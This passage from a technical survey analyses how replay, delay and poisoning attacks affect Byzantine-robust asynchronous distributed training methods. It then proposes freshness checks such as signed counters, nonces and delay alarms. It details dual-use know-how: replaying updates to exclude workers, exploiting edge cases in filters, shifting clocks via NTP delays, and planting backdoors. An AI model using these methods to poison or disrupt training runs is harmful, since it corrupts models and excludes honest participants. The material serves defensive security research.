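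Kang and Li (2024) found that equally stale updates tend to lie close together, so *AsyncFilter* groups updates by staleness. The server keeps a running average for each level of staleness and measures how far each update is from the average for its level. It then divides the updates into three clusters by distance and rejects the farthest cluster.

The most recent method fills in for absent workers. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, have the server estimate what each of them would send now. If worker k last sent gradient g_k, computed on model w_old, the estimate for the current model w is

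ĝ_k = g_k + H(w − w_old)

where H approximates how the gradient changes as the model moves. The server works out H from the three previous rounds. In the one-parameter model with a curvature of 1, a gradient of 1 recorded at x = 1 becomes 0.1 when the model reaches x = 0.1, which is exactly right.

When an update arrives, SecureAFL first applies a filter similar to Kardam's, but compares the update with the same worker's previous one, which avoids the mismatched distances in Kardam's formula. The limit is the 80th percentile of past ratios, so the filter should reject roughly a fifth of updates even when every worker is honest. The server then takes the median, parameter by parameter, of the update and the estimates for all the other workers. If the filter rejected the update, the server uses the estimates alone.

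### Does a replay count as a second vote?

Zeno++ treats every copy of a gradient as a new gradient. The server does not check who sent a gradient or record which ones it has accepted, so an attacker can send the same one any number of times.

Rescaling removes much of the harm. In the earlier example of a gradient replayed after every genuine update, Zeno++ would shrink each copy as the model approached zero, so the copies would only speed up training, provided zero was also the best value for the trusted data. An attacker has more options with a large model, because a gradient can agree with v overall and still favor one site's data in many other directions. The attacker could keep repeating such a gradient as long as it passed the test.

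AsyncFilter's published algorithm does not check for duplicates either, and an old update may even look more normal than a new one. Workers send whole sets of parameters, and with only eight sites, the server may receive only one set per round at a given level of staleness. The running average then gives every past round equal weight, so it lags behind a model that is still improving. If the values of x received so far are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.7. A replayed 0.6 is much closer to this average than a new value of 0.2 from an honest worker.

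BASGD, Catalyst and SecureAFL tie each update to the worker that sent it, so an attacker cannot make a copied update count as another worker's, but can still misuse the copy.

In BASGD, a replayed copy of a gradient goes into the same buffer as the original. Suppose workers A, B and C share a buffer and send one gradient each, so A's gradient makes up a third of the buffer's average. Three extra copies would raise that to two-thirds, but the median across buffers limits how much one buffer can affect the update. A copy is more useful to an attacker if it arrives just after the server has emptied the buffers. The server can then make its next update without any new gradient from A, B or C, because their buffer already contains the copy.

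Catalyst accepts one update per worker for each model version. The server determines an update's version from its own record of what it last sent that worker, not from the message. After worker A has sent its update on version 10 and the server has replied with version 11, an attacker could deliver a copy of the old update. The server would record the copy as A's update on version 11, then discard A's real update on version 11 as a duplicate. By repeating this every round, the attacker could keep A's contribution permanently out of date. The grouping step might reject a very old copy, but an update from the previous round would probably pass.

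In SecureAFL, each worker has one place in the median, so a copy cannot give A a second place. But a copy may still pass the filter, which divides the change in a worker's gradient by the distance between the two model versions the worker used. For an exact copy of A's last update, both the change and the distance are zero. Gao and colleagues do not say how the server should treat 0/0, because they assume that each update comes from a newer version than the one before. If the server trusts the version number in the message, a compromised worker can relabel the copy with a different one and get a ratio of zero, the best possible score.

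The server updates the model every time a copy arrives, even if it rejects the copy. A burst of copies would therefore make it update the model repeatedly using little more than estimates. Gao and colleagues tested a version of SecureAFL that ignored all received updates and used only estimates. Without any attack, it misclassified 41% of clothing images, compared with 12% for the full method.

### What happens to an update that arrives late?

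These methods greatly limit the effect of a single gradient that an attacker has held for a long time. In the attack that Alistarh and colleagues analyzed, Zeno++ would shrink the old gradient so that it moved the model by less than 0.00001 instead of 0.1. BASGD and SecureAFL would leave it at full size, but they would take the median of it and other values, most of which were close to zero.

AsyncFilter and Catalyst also set age limits, which an attacker can use to exclude a worker. In most of its tests, AsyncFilter accepted only updates with staleness below 20. When Kang and Li raised the limit from 5 to 20, accuracy fell, though it stayed above 80% under both attacks in that test. An operator who wants the best accuracy may therefore choose a low limit, which makes exclusion easier.

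In its tests, Catalyst ignored updates more than four versions old, and late updates lost most of their weight well before that limit. With eight workers and f = 2, an on-time update gets 20% of the weight in an average of five updates, while one that is four versions late gets at most about 3%.

AsyncFilter can also reject updates that are within its age limit. The server always discards the farthest of the three clusters, even if every worker is honest. An attacker who delays an update changes which running average the server compares it with, and an average of only a few updates is an unreliable measure of what is normal.

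Reordering matters most when the server is about to update the model. In BASGD, the order of gradients within a buffer makes no difference, but a gradient that arrives just after the last buffer fills waits for the next step. In Catalyst, the first 2f + 1 workers to report on the latest model supply the main update, so an attacker who controls the order can decide which workers count in full. Catalyst's threat model covers part of this problem, since it assumes that malicious workers know when everyone else will report and can send their own updates just before or after.

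The proofs for these methods make different assumptions about delay:

- Zeno++ allows workers' gradients to be arbitrarily late. Its guarantee counts accepted updates rather than hours, and assumes that the trusted data resembles the training data.
- BASGD's guarantee holds if Byzantine workers and heavily delayed workers together number no more than r. With r = 3, two malicious workers and two delayed honest ones are already too many.
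- SecureAFL's guarantee includes an error that further training does not remove. Part of this error grows with the square of the longest delay, so raising the maximum delay from 10 to 50 makes that part 25 times larger. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth would cancel the increase.

BASGD's condition suits an attacker on the network best, because delaying an honest worker uses up the same allowance as compromising one.

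### Delays that stop training or exclude a site

Like Catalyst, BASGD with 2f + 1 buffers needs gradients from at least 2f + 1 workers before it can update the model. With either method, an attacker can therefore stop a run with n workers by silencing n − 2f of them, the same number as for Kardam. The table applies this to a run across eight sites.

| Byzantine sites tolerated | Sites needed for an update | Silenced sites that stop training |
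|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 |

BASGD has a timer to deal with unresponsive workers. If the server has not updated the model within a set time, it empties every buffer and redistributes the workers that are still responding. The limit was one second in the image tests and five seconds in the language tests. Resetting helps if all the workers assigned to one buffer stop responding, but not if fewer workers are responding than there are buffers. Each reset also discards honest gradients that have already arrived. An attacker could waste a lot of work by waiting for training to resume and then blocking a different site.

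Zeno++ does not wait for a minimum number of workers, so training continues as long as some acceptable gradients get through. But if the attacker blocks one site, the model learns nothing more from that site's data. The server uses its trusted dataset only to judge gradients, so that dataset cannot replace the missing data.

SecureAFL is the only one of the five methods that still represents a worker that has gone silent, but its estimates of missing updates are rough. On clothing images, the average error was 81% of the length of the true update early in training and 59% near the end, in a run where workers kept reporting. The estimate for a worker that had been silent for thousands of updates would probably be worse, and it would not reflect any data the worker had processed since it went silent. A median also gives unusual values little influence, so a worker with unusual data might have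 little effect on the model even if all its updates arrived.

Estimating updates takes a lot of memory for large models. The server stores three differences per worker, each as large as the model. With eight workers and 5 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the differences take up 240 GB. Gao and colleagues measured running times only for models with up to a million parameters.

### What the experiments tested

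All five papers tested attacks on the contents of updates or on the training data, and none let an attacker control the delays.

| Method | Attacks tested | Source of delays | Attacker controlled delays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno++ | Reversed and enlarged gradients; wrong labels | Random, up to 5, 10 or 15 | No |
| BASGD | Added noise; reversed and enlarged gradients; two attacks based on honest workers' gradients | Random multiples of computing time | No |
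| AsyncFilter | Four kinds of altered update | A few very slow workers among many fast ones | No |
| Catalyst | Random updates; reversed and enlarged updates; a backdoor | Random computing times, averaging 100 seconds | No, although the threat model allows attackers to time their own updates |
| SecureAFL | Ten attacks, five of which planted backdoors | Server gave workers randomly chosen old models | No |

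The SecureAFL paper contains the hardest test of staleness. Gao and colleagues trained on clothing images and raised the maximum delay from 5 to 50. They report that SecureAFL's error remained low at a maximum of 50 under a range of attacks, and that backdoors rarely worked. At the default maximum of 10, SecureAFL had misclassified 12% to 18% of test images, depending on the attack. BASGD became unstable as delays grew, and Zeno++ got noticeably worse.

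This is good evidence that SecureAFL tolerates stale gradients, but a delay attack would be different. At each step of the test, the server picked a random worker and gave it a random model at most 50 versions old. Honest and malicious workers were equally likely to get an old model, and long absences were rare. An attacker could delay only the honest updates, or keep the same site out for the whole run.

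The comparison may also be unfair to Zeno++. Gao and colleagues gave its server 100 trusted examples, while Xie and colleagues used 2,500. Zeno++ did much worse as the workers' data became less alike, which Gao and colleagues attribute to its dependence on trusted data.

The tests also differ greatly from DiLoCo training. They used small models, and none combined these defenses with an outer optimizer that has its own momentum.

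### Attackers who choose how often they take part

*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a timing attack. Its attackers control what their own workers send and how often those workers report, but they cannot delay anyone else. The server updates the model at regular intervals, using whatever has arrived. In the tests, honest workers needed between one and six intervals to train, while the malicious workers reported in every interval.

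This gave the attackers a much larger share of the updates than their 20% share of the workers (12 of 60). If the honest workers' speeds were evenly spread, each reported in about 41% of intervals on average, so the 48 honest workers together sent about 20 updates per interval. The attackers' 12 updates were then about 38% of the total.

Malicious updates were also always as fresh as the freshest honest ones. Pang and colleagues count staleness, τ, from 1 and describe weighting updates by 1/τ as the most common rule. Under that rule, the attackers would have about half the total weight.

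Stale updates naturally differ from one another, which helps the attackers hide. PoiSAFL first trains a model to give wrong answers. It then trains each malicious worker's model to imitate that one while still giving enough right answers to keep its loss acceptable. Finally, it scales each resulting model to be no farther from the shared model than a very stale honest update might be. The attackers estimate that distance using one of their own models from several rounds earlier.

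The table shows by how many percentage points the attacks lowered accuracy on clothing images. AFLGuard and Sageflow check updates against trusted data, while FLARE compares one layer of the workers' models.

| Defense | Accuracy without attack | Loss from the strongest of six earlier attacks | Loss from PoiSAFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 89.1% | 7.1 | 58.8 |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 89.9% | 11.8 | 36.2 |
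| AFLGuard | 89.9% | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Sageflow | 89.4% | 0.9 | 28.2 |
| FLARE | 89.2% | 21.8 | 22.9 |

Pang and colleagues say the six earlier attacks did so little harm partly because malicious workers reported at their normal speeds. But PoiSAFL changes both the contents of the updates and how often workers send them, so these figures do not isolate the effect of frequency.

Another test by Pang and colleagues gives indirect evidence. They made the slowest 20% of workers malicious and used two simple attacks, wrong labels and reversed updates. Both did more harm when the server combined updates at regular intervals than in fully asynchronous training, where slow workers supply a smaller share of the updates.

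Higher staleness limits also made PoiSAFL more damaging under all five defenses in that test. An on-path attacker could therefore help a poisoning attack by making honest updates later and more varied. Blocking honest updates would help even more, because a median cannot protect a model when most of the updates are malicious. In the 60-worker run, holding back nine of the roughly 20 honest updates in each interval would leave 11 honest updates against 12 malicious ones.

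SecureAFL should cope better with this combination because it still includes silent workers in the median. Gao and colleagues did not test SecureAFL against PoiSAFL, which they list as a defense rather than an attack.

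## How can a training system check that an update is fresh?

A server can catch replays and refuse updates that are too old if each update carries a signed label and the server records what it has accepted. The label doesn't show whether someone delayed the update in transit. The server can limit this delay by sending a random number with each round's model, but an attacker can still hold an update for as long as the limit allows.

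The check described here combines standard methods from network security. No published training system appears to use all of them together.

### What each update should carry

The sequence numbers in TLS and IPsec count records and packets, so the training software needs labels of its own. The worker attaches these fields to each update and signs them all together:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | A random number that the server draws every time it starts or restarts |
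| Worker identity | Shows which key and which record the server should use |
| Counter | Goes up by one with each update the worker creates |
| Round and fragment | Show which merge and which part of the model the update is for |
| Hash of the starting model | Identifies the parameters the worker started from |
| Hash of the update | Ties the label to the contents |

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing a single bit of the data gives a different hash. When an update arrives, the server takes these steps:

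1. Verify the signature and check that the contents match their hash.
2. Reject the update if its run identifier is not the current one.
3. Reject it if its counter is not higher than the last one accepted from this worker.
4. Reject it if this worker has already supplied an update for the same round and fragment.
5. Look up the hash of the starting model in the server's own list of versions and compute τ. Reject the update if the hash is unknown or τ is above the limit.
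6. Record the counter, round and fragment, and merge the update.

Steps 3 and 4 overlap because an attacker can make a worker resend an update, as described earlier. The counter catches the repeat if the worker sends the same message again, but only step 4 catches it if the worker's software builds a new message with a new counter.

In step 5, the server works out the staleness itself because a declared version number may be wrong. It also can't rely on its record of the last model it sent to a worker, since an attacker may have held that model back. The hash identifies the parameters an honest worker used.

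The server must save its record and the merged model together. If it crashes after saving the model but before saving the record, it will accept the same update again after restarting.

Large updates are sent in many pieces, and signing each piece separately is not enough. *RFC 9175* (Amsüss, Preuß Mattsson and Selander), a standard for small networked devices, describes how an attacker could replace pieces of a later message with pieces of an earlier one, even if every piece is genuine. A single ordered connection prevents this, but a worker may spread an update over several connections. The hash of the whole update would still expose the swap.

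### Five messages

Suppose the server has crashed, restored version 110 of the model and drawn a new run identifier, 7F, to replace 3C. It merges updates once per round, each merge creates one new version, and the staleness limit is 4. Five messages then arrive:

| Message | Run | Counter (last accepted) | Starting version | Server's version | τ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's update from before the crash | 3C | 45 (44) | 110 | 111 | 1 | Reject: old run |
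| A's new update | 7F | 58 (57) | 116 | 116 | 0 | Accept |
| A copy of A's update | 7F | 58 (58) | 116 | 116 | 0 | Reject: counter already used |
| B's update after a long stall | 7F | 31 (30) | 110 | 116 | 6 | Reject: too old |
| D's update, which an attacker held for one round | 7F | 72 (71) | 116 | 117 | 1 | Accept |

D's update passes every test because nothing in it is false. The server could reject it by accepting only updates with τ = 0, but that would also reject every honest update that was even slightly slow.

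### How restoring a checkpoint revives old messages

C's update fails only because of its run identifier. The server had already accepted this update, with counter 45, before the crash. Restoring the checkpoint erased both the merge and the record of it, so C's last recorded counter is 44 again and 45 passes the check. The hash of version 110 is also valid, because the server has just gone back to that version.

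A copy of the update could come from an intermediary that decrypts the traffic, a queue of unsent messages, or a storage service that still holds the file. Merging the copy once would do little harm by itself, since the restored model no longer contains that update. But C also restarts from version 110, and if it trains on the same data again, those data count twice. If C also reuses counter 45, the server rejects its real update as a duplicate.

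The model hash gives some protection against updates from later in the abandoned run. After the restart, the server will create a second version 111, which will probably differ slightly from the first. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which describes the Psyche training network, explains that even identical chips may produce slightly different results from the same data. The restored server therefore won't recognize the old version's hash. A server that compared only version numbers would accept updates based on the old version.

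The new run identifier closes the gap completely if it is random. If the server instead numbered its restarts and stored the number in the checkpoint, restoring the same checkpoint twice would produce the same number twice. A new identifier also makes the server discard honest updates that were in transit when it crashed.

A worker can also lose its counter when it restarts. If it began again at 1, the server would reject everything it sent. The server shouldn't reset its record on request, because old messages would then become valid again. Instead, it can send the worker a random number and accept a new starting counter only in a signed reply that contains that number. Amsüss and colleagues describe a similar way to restore sequence numbers after a reboot.

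### Why counters do not catch delay

A counter shows whether a message is a repeat and whether it arrived out of order. If A's update 60 arrives before update 59, then update 59 is late or missing. But if an attacker holds A's messages for an hour and then releases them in order, the counter doesn't reveal the delay. *Security Requirements of Time Protocols in Packet Switched Networks* (Mizrahi, 2014) points out that the victim of a delay attack still receives only one copy of each message.

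Counters, like TLS record numbers, also fail to detect reordering between workers. The server can make this reordering harmless by collecting a whole round of updates before averaging them. An attacker can then benefit only by making an update miss the round.

### Deadlines that rely on synchronized clocks

A server can detect delay if the worker includes the time in its signed label. The server subtracts that time from the time of arrival and rejects the update if the difference exceeds a limit. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, a guide to how machines can prove their state to one another, notes that the limit must allow for differences between the two clocks.

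The clocks must also be trustworthy, which is a problem for secure enclaves. Many have no clock of their own, so a customer who trains in an enclave on a cloud provider's machines may have to rely on the provider for the time.

An attacker on the network can also shift a clock. Computers usually set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). A machine sends a request at time t₁ on its own clock. The time server receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ on the server's clock, and the reply arrives at t₄ on the machine's clock. The machine then corrects its clock by

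offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

This formula assumes that both directions take equally long. Suppose the clocks already agree and each direction takes 20 milliseconds, but an attacker delays the request by another 400 milliseconds. With t₁ = 0, the other times are t₂ = t₃ = 420 and t₄ = 440. The formula gives an offset of 200 milliseconds, so the worker sets its clock that far ahead. Its next update carries a timestamp 200 milliseconds in the future, so the attacker can hold the update that much longer before it looks stale.

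Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from shifting a clock by delaying time messages, because the attacker neither changes nor reorders them. But according to the IETF's *RFC 8915*, a standard for securing NTP, the error cannot exceed half the round-trip time. Clients normally refuse a time source whose total round trip takes over one second, which limits the error to half a second. An attacker who shifted the worker's and server's clocks in opposite directions could make them differ by about a second.

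That hardly matters when a round takes many minutes. It matters more in a system that merges updates every second, or if the machines accept unauthenticated time messages, since an attacker could then set their clocks to any time. Mizrahi adds that setting a clock back may lead a machine to use an expired key.

A compromised worker doesn't need to attack any clock, because it can write whatever time it likes.

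### Sending a random number with the model

A random challenge, the remedy from NIST's 2009 guidance, can also limit an update's age without synchronized clocks. The server sends a new number with each round's model and notes the time s on its own clock. The update, signed together with that number, arrives at time r. The worker cannot have signed it before the server created the number, so the update's age is at most

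r − s

Amsüss and colleagues illustrate the method with a networked door lock. Even over an encrypted connection, the lock cannot determine when someone sent an "unlock" command, so an attacker could hold it and release it later. The lock therefore refuses the first command and replies with a challenge. If the lock creates the challenge at second 9 on its own clock and the repeated command arrives at second 10, the command is at most one second old.

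The lock needs an extra exchange of messages, but a training server doesn't, because it already sends the worker a model. The number must be hard to guess, or a compromised worker could sign updates for rounds that haven't begun.

The limit is loose because r − s includes the time the worker spent computing. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication. If the server in such a run allowed 22 minutes for a reply, an attacker could delay a typical update by 50 seconds without missing the deadline. If a worker finished computing in 15 minutes, the attacker could delay its update by almost six minutes.

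The server can tighten the limit with a second challenge. The worker reports that it has finished, receives another random number, signs the update together with that number and starts the upload. The server then times only the upload and one short exchange.

| Method | Clocks the server relies on | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | None | Repeats, and reordering of one worker's messages | No limit on delay |
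| Signed time | The worker's and its own | Time since the worker signed the update | Attacks on either clock |
| Random number with the model | Its own | Time since the server sent the model | Includes the computing time |
| Second random number before upload | Its own | Time since the worker finished | One more exchange per update |

None of these methods shows when a compromised worker computed a gradient. The IETF's guide likewise says that a random challenge shows when values were signed, but that the values themselves may be much older.

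The server can send the same random number to every worker so that it doesn't have to track one for each. It should then accept the last few numbers as well as the newest, or it will reject honest updates that were in transit when the number changed. The server has to accept more old numbers when the network is slower or the number changes more often. If messages take up to ten seconds and the number changes every second, it has to accept about ten numbers. If the number changes once per 20-minute round, the current and previous numbers are enough.

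An attacker who blocks new numbers on their way to a worker can make that worker keep using an old one. If the server creates the numbers itself, the worker's updates fail the check. The risk is greater if a separate service sends the numbers to both the worker and the server, because an attacker who also delayed them on their way to the server could get it to accept an old update as current.

### Choosing the staleness limit

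A tight staleness limit excludes slow sites, as in AsyncFilter, while a loose one admits old updates. To compare limits, suppose the server creates a new version every minute and one distant site is slower than the rest. Of every 100 updates from that site, 60 arrive with a staleness of 3, 25 with 4, 10 with 6 and 5 with 10.

| Staleness limit | Slow site's updates lost without an attack | Added delay that excludes its typical update | Longest an attacker can hold a fresh update and still get it merged |
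|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | None | About 2 minutes |
| 4 | 15% | 2 minutes | About 4 minutes |
| 8 | 5% | 6 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| 16 | 0% | 14 minutes | About 16 minutes |

No limit does well in every column, but an operator can prepare for the harm from old updates much more easily than for the exclusion of a site that holds unique data. The operator can measure the harm from old updates in advance by delaying every update in a test run by the full limit. If training becomes unstable, the operator can lower the outer learning rate, reduce momentum or choose a tighter limit. It therefore makes sense to choose the loosest limit at which training still works well, and to watch for sites whose updates keep arriving late.

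Such a test may rule out loose limits for DiLoCo, whose usual momentum leaves little room for delay.

If the server also gives old updates less weight, it can accept a site's updates yet leave the site with almost no influence on the model, so the operator should monitor how much weight each site's updates receive.

The server also needs a limit measured in time, because an attacker who slows every site can make updates arrive hours late with a staleness of zero.

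### Telling an attack from congestion

An alarm on each link can reveal delays that stay within the limits. The challenge already gives the server the total time, r − s. If the worker also signs the time d that it spent between receiving the model and starting the upload, the server can compute

time on the network = (r − s) − d

The two clocks don't have to agree, because d is a difference between two readings of the same clock. In a run with the same timings as *Covenant-72B*, if a reply takes 21 minutes and 50 seconds and the worker reports a d of 20 minutes, the messages spent 110 seconds on the network instead of the usual 70. If someone had paused the worker's machine instead, the extra time would normally appear in d. This helps the operator decide whether to examine the link or the machine, as long as the worker reports d honestly.

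The figure doesn't show why the network was slow. According to Mizrahi, an attacker can add a constant delay, vary it at random or let it drift slowly. Random variation looks much like congestion. Slow drift can defeat an alarm that compares each delay with a recent average, because the average rises along with the delay. If each round took 21 minutes and an attacker increased the delay by one second per round, the added delay would reach a minute after 21 hours. The operator should therefore also compare delays with a fixed baseline from a period when the link was known to be healthy.

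Small test messages may arrive on time even when an attacker is delaying the updates, because encrypted updates are easy to recognize by their size and timing. Padding and dummy traffic make updates harder to pick out, but sending gigabytes of dummy data would use a lot of bandwidth. The system can use less bandwidth by timing the updates themselves.

Often the operator doesn't need to know what caused a delay, because the response to both congestion and an attack is to use another route. The IETF's time standard recommends multiple sources or paths for the same reason, and notes that they help if the attacker controls only some of the paths. Sending every update by two routes would double the traffic, but each update would still count only once, because both copies carry the same counter and the server merges only the first.

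An option that sends less data is to send only the signed label by a second route as soon as the worker finishes. If the label arrives on time and the update doesn't, the label shows that the update exists, and the server can request it again by the second route. This requires physically separate routes, but two network providers may rent fibre in the same cable, and Mizrahi notes that some networks can't provide a second path.

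### What real training runs document

The most detailed published rules come from training runs open to strangers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a Templar AI system that pays workers for useful updates. The researchers used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A program called a validator scores the workers, and only updates from the 15 highest-scoring workers count in each round.

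Workers must upload their updates to cloud storage during a short "put window" at the end of each round, and the system ignores any that arrive outside it. The storage service records the time of each upload, and the blockchain that coordinates the run supplies a common clock, so a worker can't make an update seem on time by writing a false time on it.

Workers also send two parameter values from each tensor, or block of parameters, in their copy of the model. The validator compares them with its own copy:

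score = (average absolute difference) / α

Every step in this system moves each parameter up or down by the learning rate α, so a worker that has missed three steps in the same direction gets a score of 3, which is the threshold. But steps in opposite directions cancel, so if the directions were random, a worker would typically have to be about 14 steps behind to reach the threshold. The worker also supplies the values, so a dishonest one could copy them from an up-to-date model.

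Each failed check multiplies one part of the worker's score by 0.75. Five failures in a row reduce that part to about 24% of its earlier value, ignoring changes from other tests. This removes unreliable workers quickly, but it also lets an attacker push an honest worker out of the top 15, and cost it money, by delaying its uploads.

Gauntlet includes a test that a compromised worker can't pass just by relabelling an old update. Each worker gets different data in every round, and the validator checks whether the worker's update improves the model more on that data than on random data. An update from an earlier round should not. But the validator could compare only five workers per round, and it averages the results over time, so an occasional replay could get through.

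In a simulation, Lidin and colleagues paused one worker for three rounds and then let it continue from its outdated model. The worker's rating soon fell behind a normal worker's. The test covered a single delayed worker, which was not trying to hide.

*Covenant-72B* used Gauntlet for a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters. An average of 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. Lidin and colleagues kept more workers active than the run needed so that others could quickly replace any that dropped out. The extra workers make it harder to stop training by delaying a few workers, and they also mean that the run could continue smoothly without a worker that an attacker had excluded.

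Psyche relies more on the workers to check each other. A program on a blockchain tracks the stage of the run, and workers identify each result by its hash. Selected workers act as witnesses, confirming which results they have received. If enough workers report that another has gone silent, the program removes that worker and the network trains on its data again. An attacker who blocked an honest worker's messages could probably get that worker removed, although its data would not be lost.

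Psyche deliberately applies results late so workers can compute while messages travel. For example, results from step 0 enter the model at step 2. A hash shows that a result is intact but not that a worker computed it recently. Nous Research plans to detect cheating by having several workers repeat the same computation and comparing their results, but calls a practical version an open problem.

Prime Intellect, a company that organizes training across many sites, has published rules for reinforcement learning, in which workers generate text with a copy of the model and a central trainer learns from the results. The workers send text rather than updates, but the text can still come from an old model. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), workers used a model at least two steps old because sending out new parameters took time. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes labelling all gradients, models and generated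 text with a step number. In its example of training with a one-step delay, the model that generates the text can be at most one step old.

*ECHO-2* (2026) presents a system that lets the operator set the maximum staleness, and derives a worst-case bound on how old the model can be. These limits are meant to keep training accurate and efficient, but they would also keep very old text out of the run. They don't protect a site that an attacker has cut off from new parameters, because everything the site generates will soon be too old to use.
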